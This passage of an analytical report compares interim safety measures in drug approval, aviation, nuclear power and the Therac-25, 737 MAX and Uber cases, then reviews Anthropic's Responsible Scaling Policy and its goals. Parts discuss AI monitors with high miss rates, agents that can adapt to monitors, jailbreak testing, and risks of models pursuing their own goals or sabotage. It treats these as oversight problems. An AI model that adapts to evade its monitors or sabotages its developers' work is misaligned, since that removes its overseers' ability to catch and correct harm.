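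Among the 171 approvals with a final outcome, the FDA's early judgement held up in 81%. The unresolved ones will probably do worse. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted to full approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest. It recommends that patients and doctors treat a long delay as a warning. A manufacturer with a weak drug also has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Some confirmatory trials measure only another surrogate, so confirmation can be weaker evidence than it seems.

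Among approvals from before 2012 that were later withdrawn, the median time on the market was about ten years, roughly three times as long as the FDA typically took to confirm that a drug worked.

Many confirmatory trials also ran late. Concerns raised by the FDA's 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab led the health department's inspector general to examine the accelerated approval programme in *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. According to Whitehall Training's summary, *FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Causes Concerns Over Delays in Confirmatory Trials*, 104 of 278 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished trials, and 35 of those trials (34%) were past their original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late.

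The 35 overdue trials come to about 13% of all the approvals. Neither percentage includes trials that had finished late. Meanwhile, the manufacturers kept selling the drugs. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* reports that the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on drugs with overdue trials from 2018 to 2021.

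Congress strengthened the FDA's powers at the end of 2022. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug, and manufacturers must report their progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. IntuitionLabs, a company that writes about the drug industry, says the law also created a faster process for withdrawing approval when a manufacturer doesn't pursue its trial with due diligence.

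The power to require that trials start early is probably the most useful, because a manufacturer has the strongest reason to cooperate while it is still waiting for FDA approval. Since 2014 the agency had asked in its guidance for trials to be under way at approval, or at least for an agreed plan, but manufacturers can resist guidance more easily than law. By the same reasoning, the imagined company's managers should insist on seeing a working prototype of the March monitor before they switch on the agent in January.

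It is still hard to tell how well the reform works. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, studied trial delays from before the reform and thought it important to monitor whether delays would fall or the FDA would need more authority. In 2026, the FDA's database listed 125 cancer approvals with a verified benefit and 56 still awaiting verification, according to IntuitionLabs.

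### Why aviation's deadlines work better

| | Aviation | Nuclear fire protection | Accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure the gap? | Yes, a named item doesn't work | Partly, through fire tests | Not until the trial ends |
| How long may it last? | 3, 10 or 120 days for most items | Until a "prompt" repair | A period the FDA sets for each trial |
| Who gives permission? | The FAA approves the list in advance | The NRC approves the fire programme, and the operator starts the measure | The FDA approves each use of the drug |
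| What happens after a missed deadline? | The aircraft stays on the ground | The NRC considers enforcement | Sales continue unless the FDA or the manufacturer acts |

All three systems have an independent regulator, so independence alone doesn't prevent long delays. It doesn't guarantee good decisions either. A later review by the HHS inspector general, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, found problems with 3 of the 24 drugs it examined.

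What happens after a missed deadline probably matters more. If nobody acts, an aircraft stays on the ground, but a nuclear plant with an unresolved fire barrier problem keeps running and a drug with a late trial stays on sale. To stop either one, an official has to start a dispute with a company that has more to lose than the official has to gain.

Short deadlines also limit the damage when somebody misjudges a risk. An airline can fly with a category C fault for at most 20 days on its own authority, while the five-year fire watch lasted about 90 times as long.

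However, aviation may be strict partly because strictness causes little disruption. An airline that grounds one aircraft usually has others, whereas shutting down a reactor removes a large source of electricity, and withdrawing a drug may deprive patients of an effective treatment. Regulators are reluctant to impose such drastic penalties, and a deadline backed only by a drastic penalty tends to be extended, as happened with automatic braking on US trains.

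A smaller penalty that takes effect automatically may therefore work better than a severe one that nobody expects to be enforced. If the imagined company doubts that its managers would switch off a popular agent on 31 March, it could arrange for the number of sessions to halve that day and for the agent to stop a month later.

Aviation also has the advantage that a mechanic can tell whether a landing light works. Nuclear plants and the NRC believed for years that Thermo-Lag fire wrap protected the cables when it didn't. An AI monitor is more like the fire wrap, because a bad one can look like a good one until somebody tests it.

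### Where the comparison with AI fails

Engineers know a great deal about how aircraft parts fail. An airline that wants to add an item to the master list must tell the FAA how losing that item would affect the flight, what the next most critical failure would be, and how much work the loss would add for the crew. An AI developer could not answer those questions nearly as well about a monitor. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, had a miss rate of 17% in one test and 81% in the other. With that much uncertainty, nobody can confidently say whether a gap is safe for 3 days or 120.

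Accelerated approval is a closer comparison because the FDA also gives permission without knowing how well the product works. AI developers could copy two of its requirements by having the study that will settle the question under way before launch and by telling users plainly what is still unproven. But a new model can make last month's test of a monitor obsolete, whereas the results of a drug trial can stay valid for years.

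The hazards in aviation and nuclear power are also more stable. An aircraft is no more likely to meet icing conditions because its de-icing equipment is broken, and a fire is no more likely to start near a cable because the cable is unwrapped. Attackers and AI agents, by contrast, can adapt to a monitor.

Engineers can misjudge even a stable hazard. US nuclear plant operators typically assumed that electrical malfunctions during a fire would happen one at a time, until tests in 2001 showed that several could happen at once or in quick succession. They had been running reactors for decades by then, so AI developers should expect such surprises much more often.

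AI use can also grow far faster than aircraft use. An airliner makes roughly the same number of flights each week, so doubling the time allowed for a repair roughly doubles the number of flights made before it is fixed. If the imagined company followed the aviation rule and doubled its three-month deadline while use of the agent doubled every three months, the extra misses would triple.

The FAA's category A offers a possible remedy, because its limits can be set in flights or hours instead of days. At its present rate, the company will run roughly 4,300 sessions by the end of March, so its permission could end on 31 March or after 4,300 sessions, whichever came first. The deadline would come sooner if usage grew quickly.

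Safeguards are easier to replace in AI than in nuclear power. A nuclear operator may have to strip out defective wrap and replace it during a shutdown, whereas an AI developer can apply a better monitor to every new session as soon as it has one. The developer can also switch an agent off in seconds, without stranding passengers as grounding an aircraft would. Repairs that take years are therefore harder to excuse in AI, unless they depend on research that nobody knows how to finish.

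The largest difference between these fields and AI is the regulator. The FAA assigns inspectors to each airline and can withdraw permission to fly, while AI developers have mostly approved their own exceptions, as Anthropic's senior officers could under its earlier safety policy. An outside evaluator could check a developer's list of gaps and report a missed date, but couldn't stop a deployment. Until someone has that power, a developer can adopt a partial substitute by letting someone outside the product team decide whether to renew an exception.

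## Accidents that happened while a fix was pending

Interim measures can fail even under outside supervision. In January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation machine with a history of overdoses, overdosed another patient while the FDA was overseeing its repairs. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while Uber was relying on a human operator to brake in emergencies. In March 2019, a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed while the FAA was relying on pilots to cope with a fault that Boeing hadn't yet fixed.

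### The Therac-25: a precaution against one fault

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer with either electrons or X-rays. The X-ray mode needed a beam about 100 times stronger because the equipment in the beam's path absorbed so much of it. Software rotated a turntable to put the right equipment in place. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive a dangerously concentrated beam. Earlier models had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left much of that job to software in the Therac-25.

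*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the eleven Therac-25 machines in use gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson's *Medical Devices* adds that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so AECL's internal decisions are only partly known.

AECL probably misdiagnosed the problem from the start. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that signaled the turntable's position to the computer. They asked users to check the position by eye, then modified the switch and let them return to normal procedures. AECL claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, though it admitted to the FDA that it was not sure of the cause.

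The visual check was crude, but it may well have been better than the repair that replaced it, because it didn't depend on knowing why the turntable was in the wrong place. That December, a machine in Yakima, Washington, overdosed a patient despite having the modified switch. The hospital's staff ruled out a malfunction partly because of AECL's safety figure. They considered whether the patient's heating pad had caused the injury, and eventually recorded the cause as unknown.

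Canada's radiation regulator had also asked AECL in November 1985 to make the machine shut down fully after a dose error. Operators could restart it with one key, and they had got used to doing so because errors were frequent. One clinic saw about 40 on some days. AECL only reduced the number of permitted restarts from five to three. The request was still pending in March 1986, when an operator in Tyler, Texas, saw an error code, pressed the key and turned the beam on a patient for a second time.

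The same clinic overdosed another patient three weeks later, and both patients died. Each time, the operator had entered X-ray mode by mistake, moved the cursor up to change it to electrons, and finished within about eight seconds. The software was setting magnets during those seconds and did not register the change, so it set part of the machine for X-rays and part for electrons. AECL's engineers had tested the machine for a day after the first overdose without finding the fault. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, found it with the operator's help, after practising until he could type fast enough to reproduce it.

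On 15 April 1986, as a stopgap, AECL told every Therac-25 user to stop using the cursor-up key, remove its cap and disable the switch underneath with tape. An operator who made a mistake would have to re-enter the whole prescription. The measure was cheap and quick, and Leveson and Turner record no later overdose from the same cause.

The FDA objected to AECL's letter because it didn't describe the defect or the danger, and seemed to suggest that the inconvenience mattered more than disabling the key. A clinic that doesn't know why the key is taped may well remove the tape. In May the FDA declared the machine defective, made AECL write to users again and demanded a corrective action plan, but clinics could keep treating patients with the machine.

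AECL submitted its first corrective plan in June 1986. It included a new circuit that would shut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse, whatever the software was doing. The FDA agreed with the general direction but wanted much more detail, including a plan for testing the software. AECL replied in September that no single test plan existed, and didn't send one until November, with its first revision of the corrective plan. The FDA asked for more changes, and AECL sent a second revision on December 22.

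On 17 January 1987, nine months after the stopgap, the machine in Yakima gave a patient an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) instead of 86. The cause was a software error unrelated to the cursor key. During set-up, the software repeatedly added one to a counter and checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to give the "set" command on one of those passes. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose.

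An AECL manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this overdose if AECL had installed them. That is plausible, because the new circuit could have protected patients regardless of which software fault made the beam dangerous. But the circuit was still awaiting approval, and the taped key protected patients from only one fault.

AECL's poor documentation caused much of the delay, and the FDA had good reason to ask how changes to the software might affect the rest of it. But the circuit was in the same package as the software changes, so patients had to wait for both. If AECL and the FDA had tested and approved the circuit separately, they might have prevented the second Yakima overdose. At least one clinic, in Vancouver, had already stopped waiting and added its own interlock, which AECL called redundant.

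In February 1987 the FDA concluded that the Therac-25 posed a significant risk of serious injury even if clinics followed the interim instructions. AECL then advised clinics to stop using it for routine treatment, and the advice remained in force until August. AECL issued the fifth and final revision of its plan in July. The FDA could have asked for that halt in May 1986, although Leveson and Turner point out that there is no simple rule for when to forbid a device that also saves lives.

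### The Boeing 737 MAX: relying on pilots to react in seconds

The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, bad data from that sensor made MCAS push down the nose of Lion Air flight 610 more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

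Boeing then sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA issued an emergency directive the following day, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a highly critical report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. If the nose kept moving down and certain other symptoms appeared, pilots were to follow an existing procedure and switch off the system that was adjusting the tail.

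Neither Boeing's bulletin nor the FAA's document mentioned MCAS, and the FAA had removed the name from its draft. Most pilots had never heard of the software. A Boeing official told the union for American Airlines pilots that the correct response was the same whatever was moving the tail. This was a fair point, but pilots first had to recognise that they needed the procedure. The symptoms on the FAA's list included a shaking control column, conflicting speed and altitude readings, and an autopilot that would not engage. Boeing's bulletin gave a similar list but didn't warn that many of the symptoms could occur at once.

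Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later found that this assumption did not account for the many simultaneous alarms. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this. One slow response can't establish how often pilots would fail, but it was a good reason to test more pilots before relying on them as the main protection.

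### How the FAA estimated the risk

In December 2018 the FAA estimated how many crashes would follow if its directive stayed in force but Boeing never fixed MCAS. It assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a life of about 30 years, and that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The Columbian reports the result as 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, or about one crash every two years. The FAA must issue at least an airworthiness directive when the result is above 0.02. It had already done so, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

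The estimate of fifteen crashes implies a small risk over a short wait, even though the total sounds like an obvious reason to ground an aircraft. It equals about one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. An average of around 310 aircraft were in service during the four months between the directive and the second crash, so the estimated chance of a crash in that period was about 1%. If deliveries had continued at the same rate, the chance would have reached about 3% by the end of July 2019, the month by which the FAA expected a fix. Officials may have found that risk tolerable.

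The calculation, however, depends heavily on how many pilots are assumed to respond incorrectly. If 1 in 10 had done so, the chance of a crash would have been about 10% by March and about 26% by the end of July. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had chosen such a figure for a different analysis by asking several FAA pilots. Their answers varied wildly, and he settled on 1 in 100. Jones said the method takes a qualitative judgement "and makes it look quantitative".

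The Lion Air crash was a reason to doubt the FAA's most important assumption, that pilots would mishandle only 1 in 100 such failures. If that were true, the FAA should have been able to find dozens of flights on which pilots had handled one. Without such a record, it had little basis for the assumption.

The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), an independent review that Congress later ordered, recommended guidance on uncertain inputs, better data on how crews perform, and independent review of important analyses. The FAA refused to discuss the MAX estimate with the panel. The transport department's inspector general later also found a lack of quantifiable data on human factors, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*. The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes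 decisions such as whether to ground a fleet, HSToday reports.

### The second crash

On 27 November 2018 the Boeing official told the pilots' union that the fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish", which would have meant early January. By March, Boeing was aiming for 12 April, according to Insurance Journal (2020). While the fix was pending, Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft, which increased the fleet exposed to the fault by about 60%, to 387. Pausing deliveries would have been an obvious restriction to impose until the fix was ready, though an expensive one.

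On 10 March 2019, when the directive had been in force for four months, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off in very similar circumstances, killing all 157 people on board.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, defended the decision to keep the MAX flying by telling committee staff that pilots are part of the system and that the FAA relies on them in many other situations. That reliance is usually justified, but it doesn't show that pilots could manage this particular task. The FAA's certification engineers also made their first detailed review of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash, and their report was still a draft when the second aircraft crashed.

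### Uber's test car: a substitute nobody checked

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, Smart Cities Dive reports, but its software kept switching between classifying her as a vehicle, a pedestrian and something else. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. At 40 miles an hour, those times correspond to distances of about 100 metres and 21 metres.

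Even then, the car didn't brake hard. *Blind Spot* explains that Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own automatic braking while the computer was driving, because the two systems were incompatible. These decisions had some justification, since a car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles endangers everyone behind it, but they left the human operator as the only protection in an emergency.

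The operator was therefore the interim measure, and the full measure would have been software that could handle emergencies alone. Uber was working on such software but apparently had no fixed date for it, so the Tempe case fits the definition of an interim measure less well than the other two. But the upgrade was feasible. After the crash, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

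The car sounded its alert about 0.2 seconds before the impact, when it was less than four metres away, which was too late for an operator who had waited for a warning to avoid the crash. The operator had to watch the road continuously and notice the danger unaided, through long periods when the car usually needed no help. People are bad at this, as the IIHS study of partly automated cars suggests.

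The operator in Tempe was watching a video on a phone, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, while its rival Cruise used two. A second person might not have seen Herzberg either, but would probably have noticed the phone. The cut weakened the interim measure while the software still depended on it.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also cites Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and failure to do enough about the complacency that automation encourages. Uber could review its operators' behaviour after each drive but rarely did. The testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

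The NTSB was right to look beyond the operator. A company that relies on one person's constant attention should expect that attention to lapse and find out how often it does. Uber had the means to check and could have learned within weeks whether its operators were using their phones.

### How the owners could have found out

Each interim measure depended on an assumption that its owner could have tested before anyone else was hurt.

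| Interim measure | What had to be true | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25: disable the cursor key | Fast editing was the only cause of overdoses | Ask whether a disabled key would have prevented the 1985 overdoses |
| 737 MAX: tell pilots to use an existing procedure | Nearly all crews could recognise the fault and respond in time | Give ordinary crews the full set of alarms in a simulator, without warning |
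| Uber: rely on the operator to brake | The operator was watching the road | Review recordings of operators at work |

The Therac-25 check is the easiest to overlook, because the stopgap worked against the fault in Tyler. But AECL still couldn't explain the Hamilton overdose with any confidence, and an FDA official later suspected that it had the same cause as the second Yakima overdose. If the fault that an interim measure addresses explains only some of the known incidents, the measure's owner should assume that the hazard is larger than that fault.

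The imagined company could make the same mistakes as Boeing and Uber. Its safety case claims that the monitor flags harmful actions in time for someone to respond, but if the engineers knew a test was coming, the records would exaggerate how fast they react. The company should set off test alarms without notice, including late in the day, and time the responses. It should also check whether the people assigned to read the agent's logs are reading them.

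A safeguard that doesn't depend on a quick human response is safer still. The older Therac-20 had the same editing fault as the Therac-25, but independent circuits prevented the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the fault only tripped fuses and breakers, sometimes three times a week when new students used the machine. The circuits worked even though nobody at the university knew the fault existed. The company's block on access to customer servers has the same advantage, as long as it is independent of the monitor.

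### The selection problem

These three cases are well known because people died. When an interim measure works until the fix arrives, there is no crash to investigate, and usually nobody writes about it. Airlines, for instance, often fly with broken equipment under the FAA's rules, and repairs made on time don't lead to congressional inquiries. Accident histories therefore show how interim measures fail but not how often. The accident reports would be identical whether the three failures were among 30 comparable measures, a rate of 10%, or among 3,000, a rate of 0.1%.

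The Therac-20 is an example of a safeguard that worked without anyone noticing. Fuses on the University of Chicago's machine had been blowing ever since the university acquired it, but university physicist Frank Borger traced the problem to the software only after he heard about the Therac-25. If the Therac-25 had kept the older machine's protective circuits, the fault might have remained a minor nuisance that nobody ever explained.

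Some failures also go unrecorded, so the true failure rate could be higher than the known cases suggest. The hospital in Yakima recognised its first overdose only after a second one more than a year later. GAO found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Nobody misses an airliner crash, but harm that gets past an AI monitor will often be easy to attribute to another cause, as when staff blame an overdose on a heating pad.

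Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The House committee obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and in several of them Boeing employees had raised the right concerns about MCAS. A search that large would probably also find worrying emails about aircraft that never crashed. The warnings still matter, but people reading them at the time may not have been able to tell them apart from false alarms.

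Estimating how often interim measures fail requires a list of all of them, including those that ended without an accident. An AI developer could keep such a list for its own deployments, though it would take years to become informative. Even if ten comparable measures had all ended without an accident, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%.

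## AI developers' commitments to future safeguards

Several AI developers have published promises about safeguards they will adopt later, and outsiders can check what happened to those promises, though nobody keeps a full list of developers' interim measures. Anthropic has the longest record. It issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, has revised it eight times since, and keeps a public log of the changes.

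### If-then commitments

Anthropic built the policy on if-then commitments. These require a developer to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, so the timing of an upgrade depends on the model's capability rather than a set date. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon, the developer would need strong defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

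Triggers suit a technology whose progress is hard to predict. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it noted that language models were essentially chat programs in 2023 but now browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. A company that set fixed dates in 2023 would probably have built some safeguards too early and others too late.

The developer still has to recognise the capability early enough to build the safeguard. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for this reason. Its tests were meant to detect the danger while a model was still about a sixfold increase in "effective compute" below the dangerous level. Effective compute counts both computing power and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten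 months. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year and the buffer would last about five months. A safeguard that takes eight months to build would then be about three months late.

### Who can change the promise

Suppose the imagined company promises to switch its agent off on 31 March if the full monitor isn't ready. If the promise is in a contract with a customer, it is binding, because the customer can go to court. If it is in the company's own safety policy, staff have to follow it, but managers can rewrite it. If it is only a goal on the company's website, managers can miss the date with no consequence beyond embarrassment.

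Most AI developers' promises about future safeguards are revisable policies or public goals. Laws in California, New York and the EU have started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but Anthropic addresses those laws in a separate document and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. Under a voluntary policy, holding a model back depends on the developer's willingness.

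Such a policy can still influence a company, because changing it takes effort and attracts attention. Anthropic's board has to approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. The company also has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. Anthropic can still weaken its policy under these rules, but it would be difficult to do so quietly.

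### The 2023 pledge and its first year

In 2023 Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stricter safeguards for more dangerous ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

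The pledge implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, but it had an exception from the start. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace that exception through the early versions. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

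The public log kept by Anthropic (2026) includes four lapses that the company admitted in October 2024, after the policy's first year:

- It finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month limit.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason in steps or taking the best of several answers.
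- In one area, its tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible for a delay of three days. The omitted techniques are more worrying, because a test that underestimates a model can fail to trigger stronger safeguards when they are needed. Anthropic thought this unlikely and began tracking such gaps in its testing. It also relaxed two of the requirements it had missed. It extended the interval between tests to six months, which it said would avoid rushed work, and replaced the fixed buffer with an informal estimate because nobody could yet measure a buffer reliably. Both reasons are good, but a clean record under the new rules means less, because a developer that rewrites its rules to match its practice will have fewer lapses to report.

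In March 2025, Anthropic dropped another promise, which was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It considered this needlessly complex because dangerous capabilities don't emerge in neat levels. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This allowed it to build more capable models before deciding how to test for the next danger.

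### Meeting the ASL-3 standard

The same October 2024 log entry gave an explicitly non-binding description of the ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic was building. Anthropic planned four layers against misuse: limits on who could use a less restricted model, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for closer analysis, and a process for finding and patching jailbreaks. The slower monitoring would run in stages to keep costs down. The security plan included requiring several people to approve access to model weights and planting fake weights to expose intruders.

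Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections as a precaution seven months later, in May 2025, because it could no longer show that its newest model fell below the danger threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The protections broadly matched the plan, with classifiers, access controls and continued searches for jailbreaks.

This is the best evidence that if-then commitments work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of the policy, believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. Researchers could build the classifiers, but other teams had to fit them into Anthropic's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partners that sell Claude to run the classifiers too. Many of those people had other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to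 cooperate. Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is judging its own policy, but his explanation is convincing because when safety work depends on many departments, each can easily postpone its part.

Anthropic changed its security standard shortly before it had to meet it. Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help through a widely shared jailbreak than through stolen weights, and that few employees could steal the weights.

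The argument may be right, but the timing weakens it. If Anthropic had narrowed the standard in 2024, it would have looked like an ordinary correction. Because it did so the month the standard took effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company had changed its mind about the threat or couldn't meet the old requirement. Karnofsky recalls that people at Anthropic disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it covered skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. A commitment that staff interpret differently needs correcting, preferably long before the deadline.

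### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. The company kept its ASL-3 protections but dropped its promise to pause if it couldn't keep risk acceptable. It moved its most demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the intelligence services of powerful states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it wouldn't promise to follow alone.

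Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. Governments had done less than it had hoped. Some of the safeguards it would eventually need might be impossible for one company to implement alone, and it cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". The triggers had also proved ambiguous. Claude models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic couldn't argue that the risk was low. But even a large laboratory trial didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time such a trial finished, more capable models were available.

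Under the old policy, Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully do the job of one of its junior remote researchers. This document would identify the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explain how Anthropic had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed this threshold but admitted that ruling it out was becoming harder. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. The change removed a requirement that was close to taking effect, but the public probably lost little information, because Anthropic had already volunteered to report on the risk of sabotage by each more capable model.

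In exchange, Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its models' dangers and safeguards and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes these as public goals that the company will grade itself on, "not hard commitments."

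The new policy still includes some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. Anthropic will hold back a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will also delay if all its rivals at that level have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. If one rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, the company will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

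These promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic remains free to pause in that case, and version 3.1 added a reminder of this. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company did pause the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. But other people can't rely on Anthropic to pause as they could if it had promised to.

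### What became of the roadmap goals

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of the company's completed or changed goals, makes the new system easy to check. The table shows the eight goals set in February 2026 and one follow-up goal from April, as they stood after the October update.

| Goal | Target date | Outcome | Stated reason or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April | More detailed goals replaced this one |
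| Follow-up: first phase of a highly secure working environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then declared complete | Staff were needed for wider security improvements |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March, with no follow-up goal | Other internal processes would supply the pressure |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete as of 8 July | An existing Anthropic framework fulfilled the goal |
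| Uphold Claude's constitution, the document describing its intended character | 1 October 2026 | Retired 19 October | Anthropic is reconsidering which alignment goals work best |
| Find jailbreaks in-house as well as outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished 6 October 2026 | An automated system matched or beat people in 24 of 24 comparisons |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open | None yet |
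| Monitor internal AI development intensively | 1 January 2027 | Open | None yet |
| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Open, and widened in October | Anthropic is building more data centres |

Anthropic has closed five of its February goals, completing four and retiring one. This is a good record, but three of the four completed goals were to start projects, write a report and publish proposals, which are easier to finish on time than a new safeguard. The three goals still open include some of the hardest.

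The exception is the goal for finding jailbreaks, a research problem with a demanding test. Anthropic compared its automated system with the people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws in the classifiers against biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of classifier, the automated system did better in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself, and eight questions is a small set, but a result this lopsided is unlikely to be luck.

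The secure-environment project shows how a follow-up goal can slip even after the original goal has succeeded. Its first phase was an inventory of the parts that an extremely secure version of Anthropic's systems would need, with rough costs and timelines. Anthropic extended the deadline from about six weeks to about six months because it thought broader improvements would do more for safety in the meantime. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had completed the inventory and built test environments, but it had largely set aside the physical security controls in the original description. Postponing the work was probably sensible if the broader improvements happened, but Anthropic doesn't have to show whether they did until July 2027, when that goal is due.

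Anthropic met the literal terms of its commitment on data retention. It had promised to finish a report and then, within six weeks, either set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't. It finished the report and announced that it wouldn't set a new goal. Either decision would have met the original goal, whatever happened to the customer data that the report was about.

The constitution goal is the hardest to grade. Anthropic kept the constitution public, added evidence from interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to its assessments, and tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews missed. The check may have been redundant, or it and the reviews may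 have missed the same conflicts. Planting some conflicting examples in the data would have helped to show which.

Anthropic has committed to avoid making its goals less ambitious merely because it can't achieve them. Its stated reasons for retiring the constitution goal don't amount to an admission that it couldn't achieve that goal. But Anthropic (2026) has set no new alignment goal to replace it, and the company could have kept the old one until it had something better.

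### Temporary use before the audit

The retired goal also included something close to an interim measure as this report uses the term. Anthropic audits powerful new models for signs of misalignment. Under the goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could "(and usually will)" let staff use a new model temporarily inside the company before the audit was complete. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within "a reasonable period of time".

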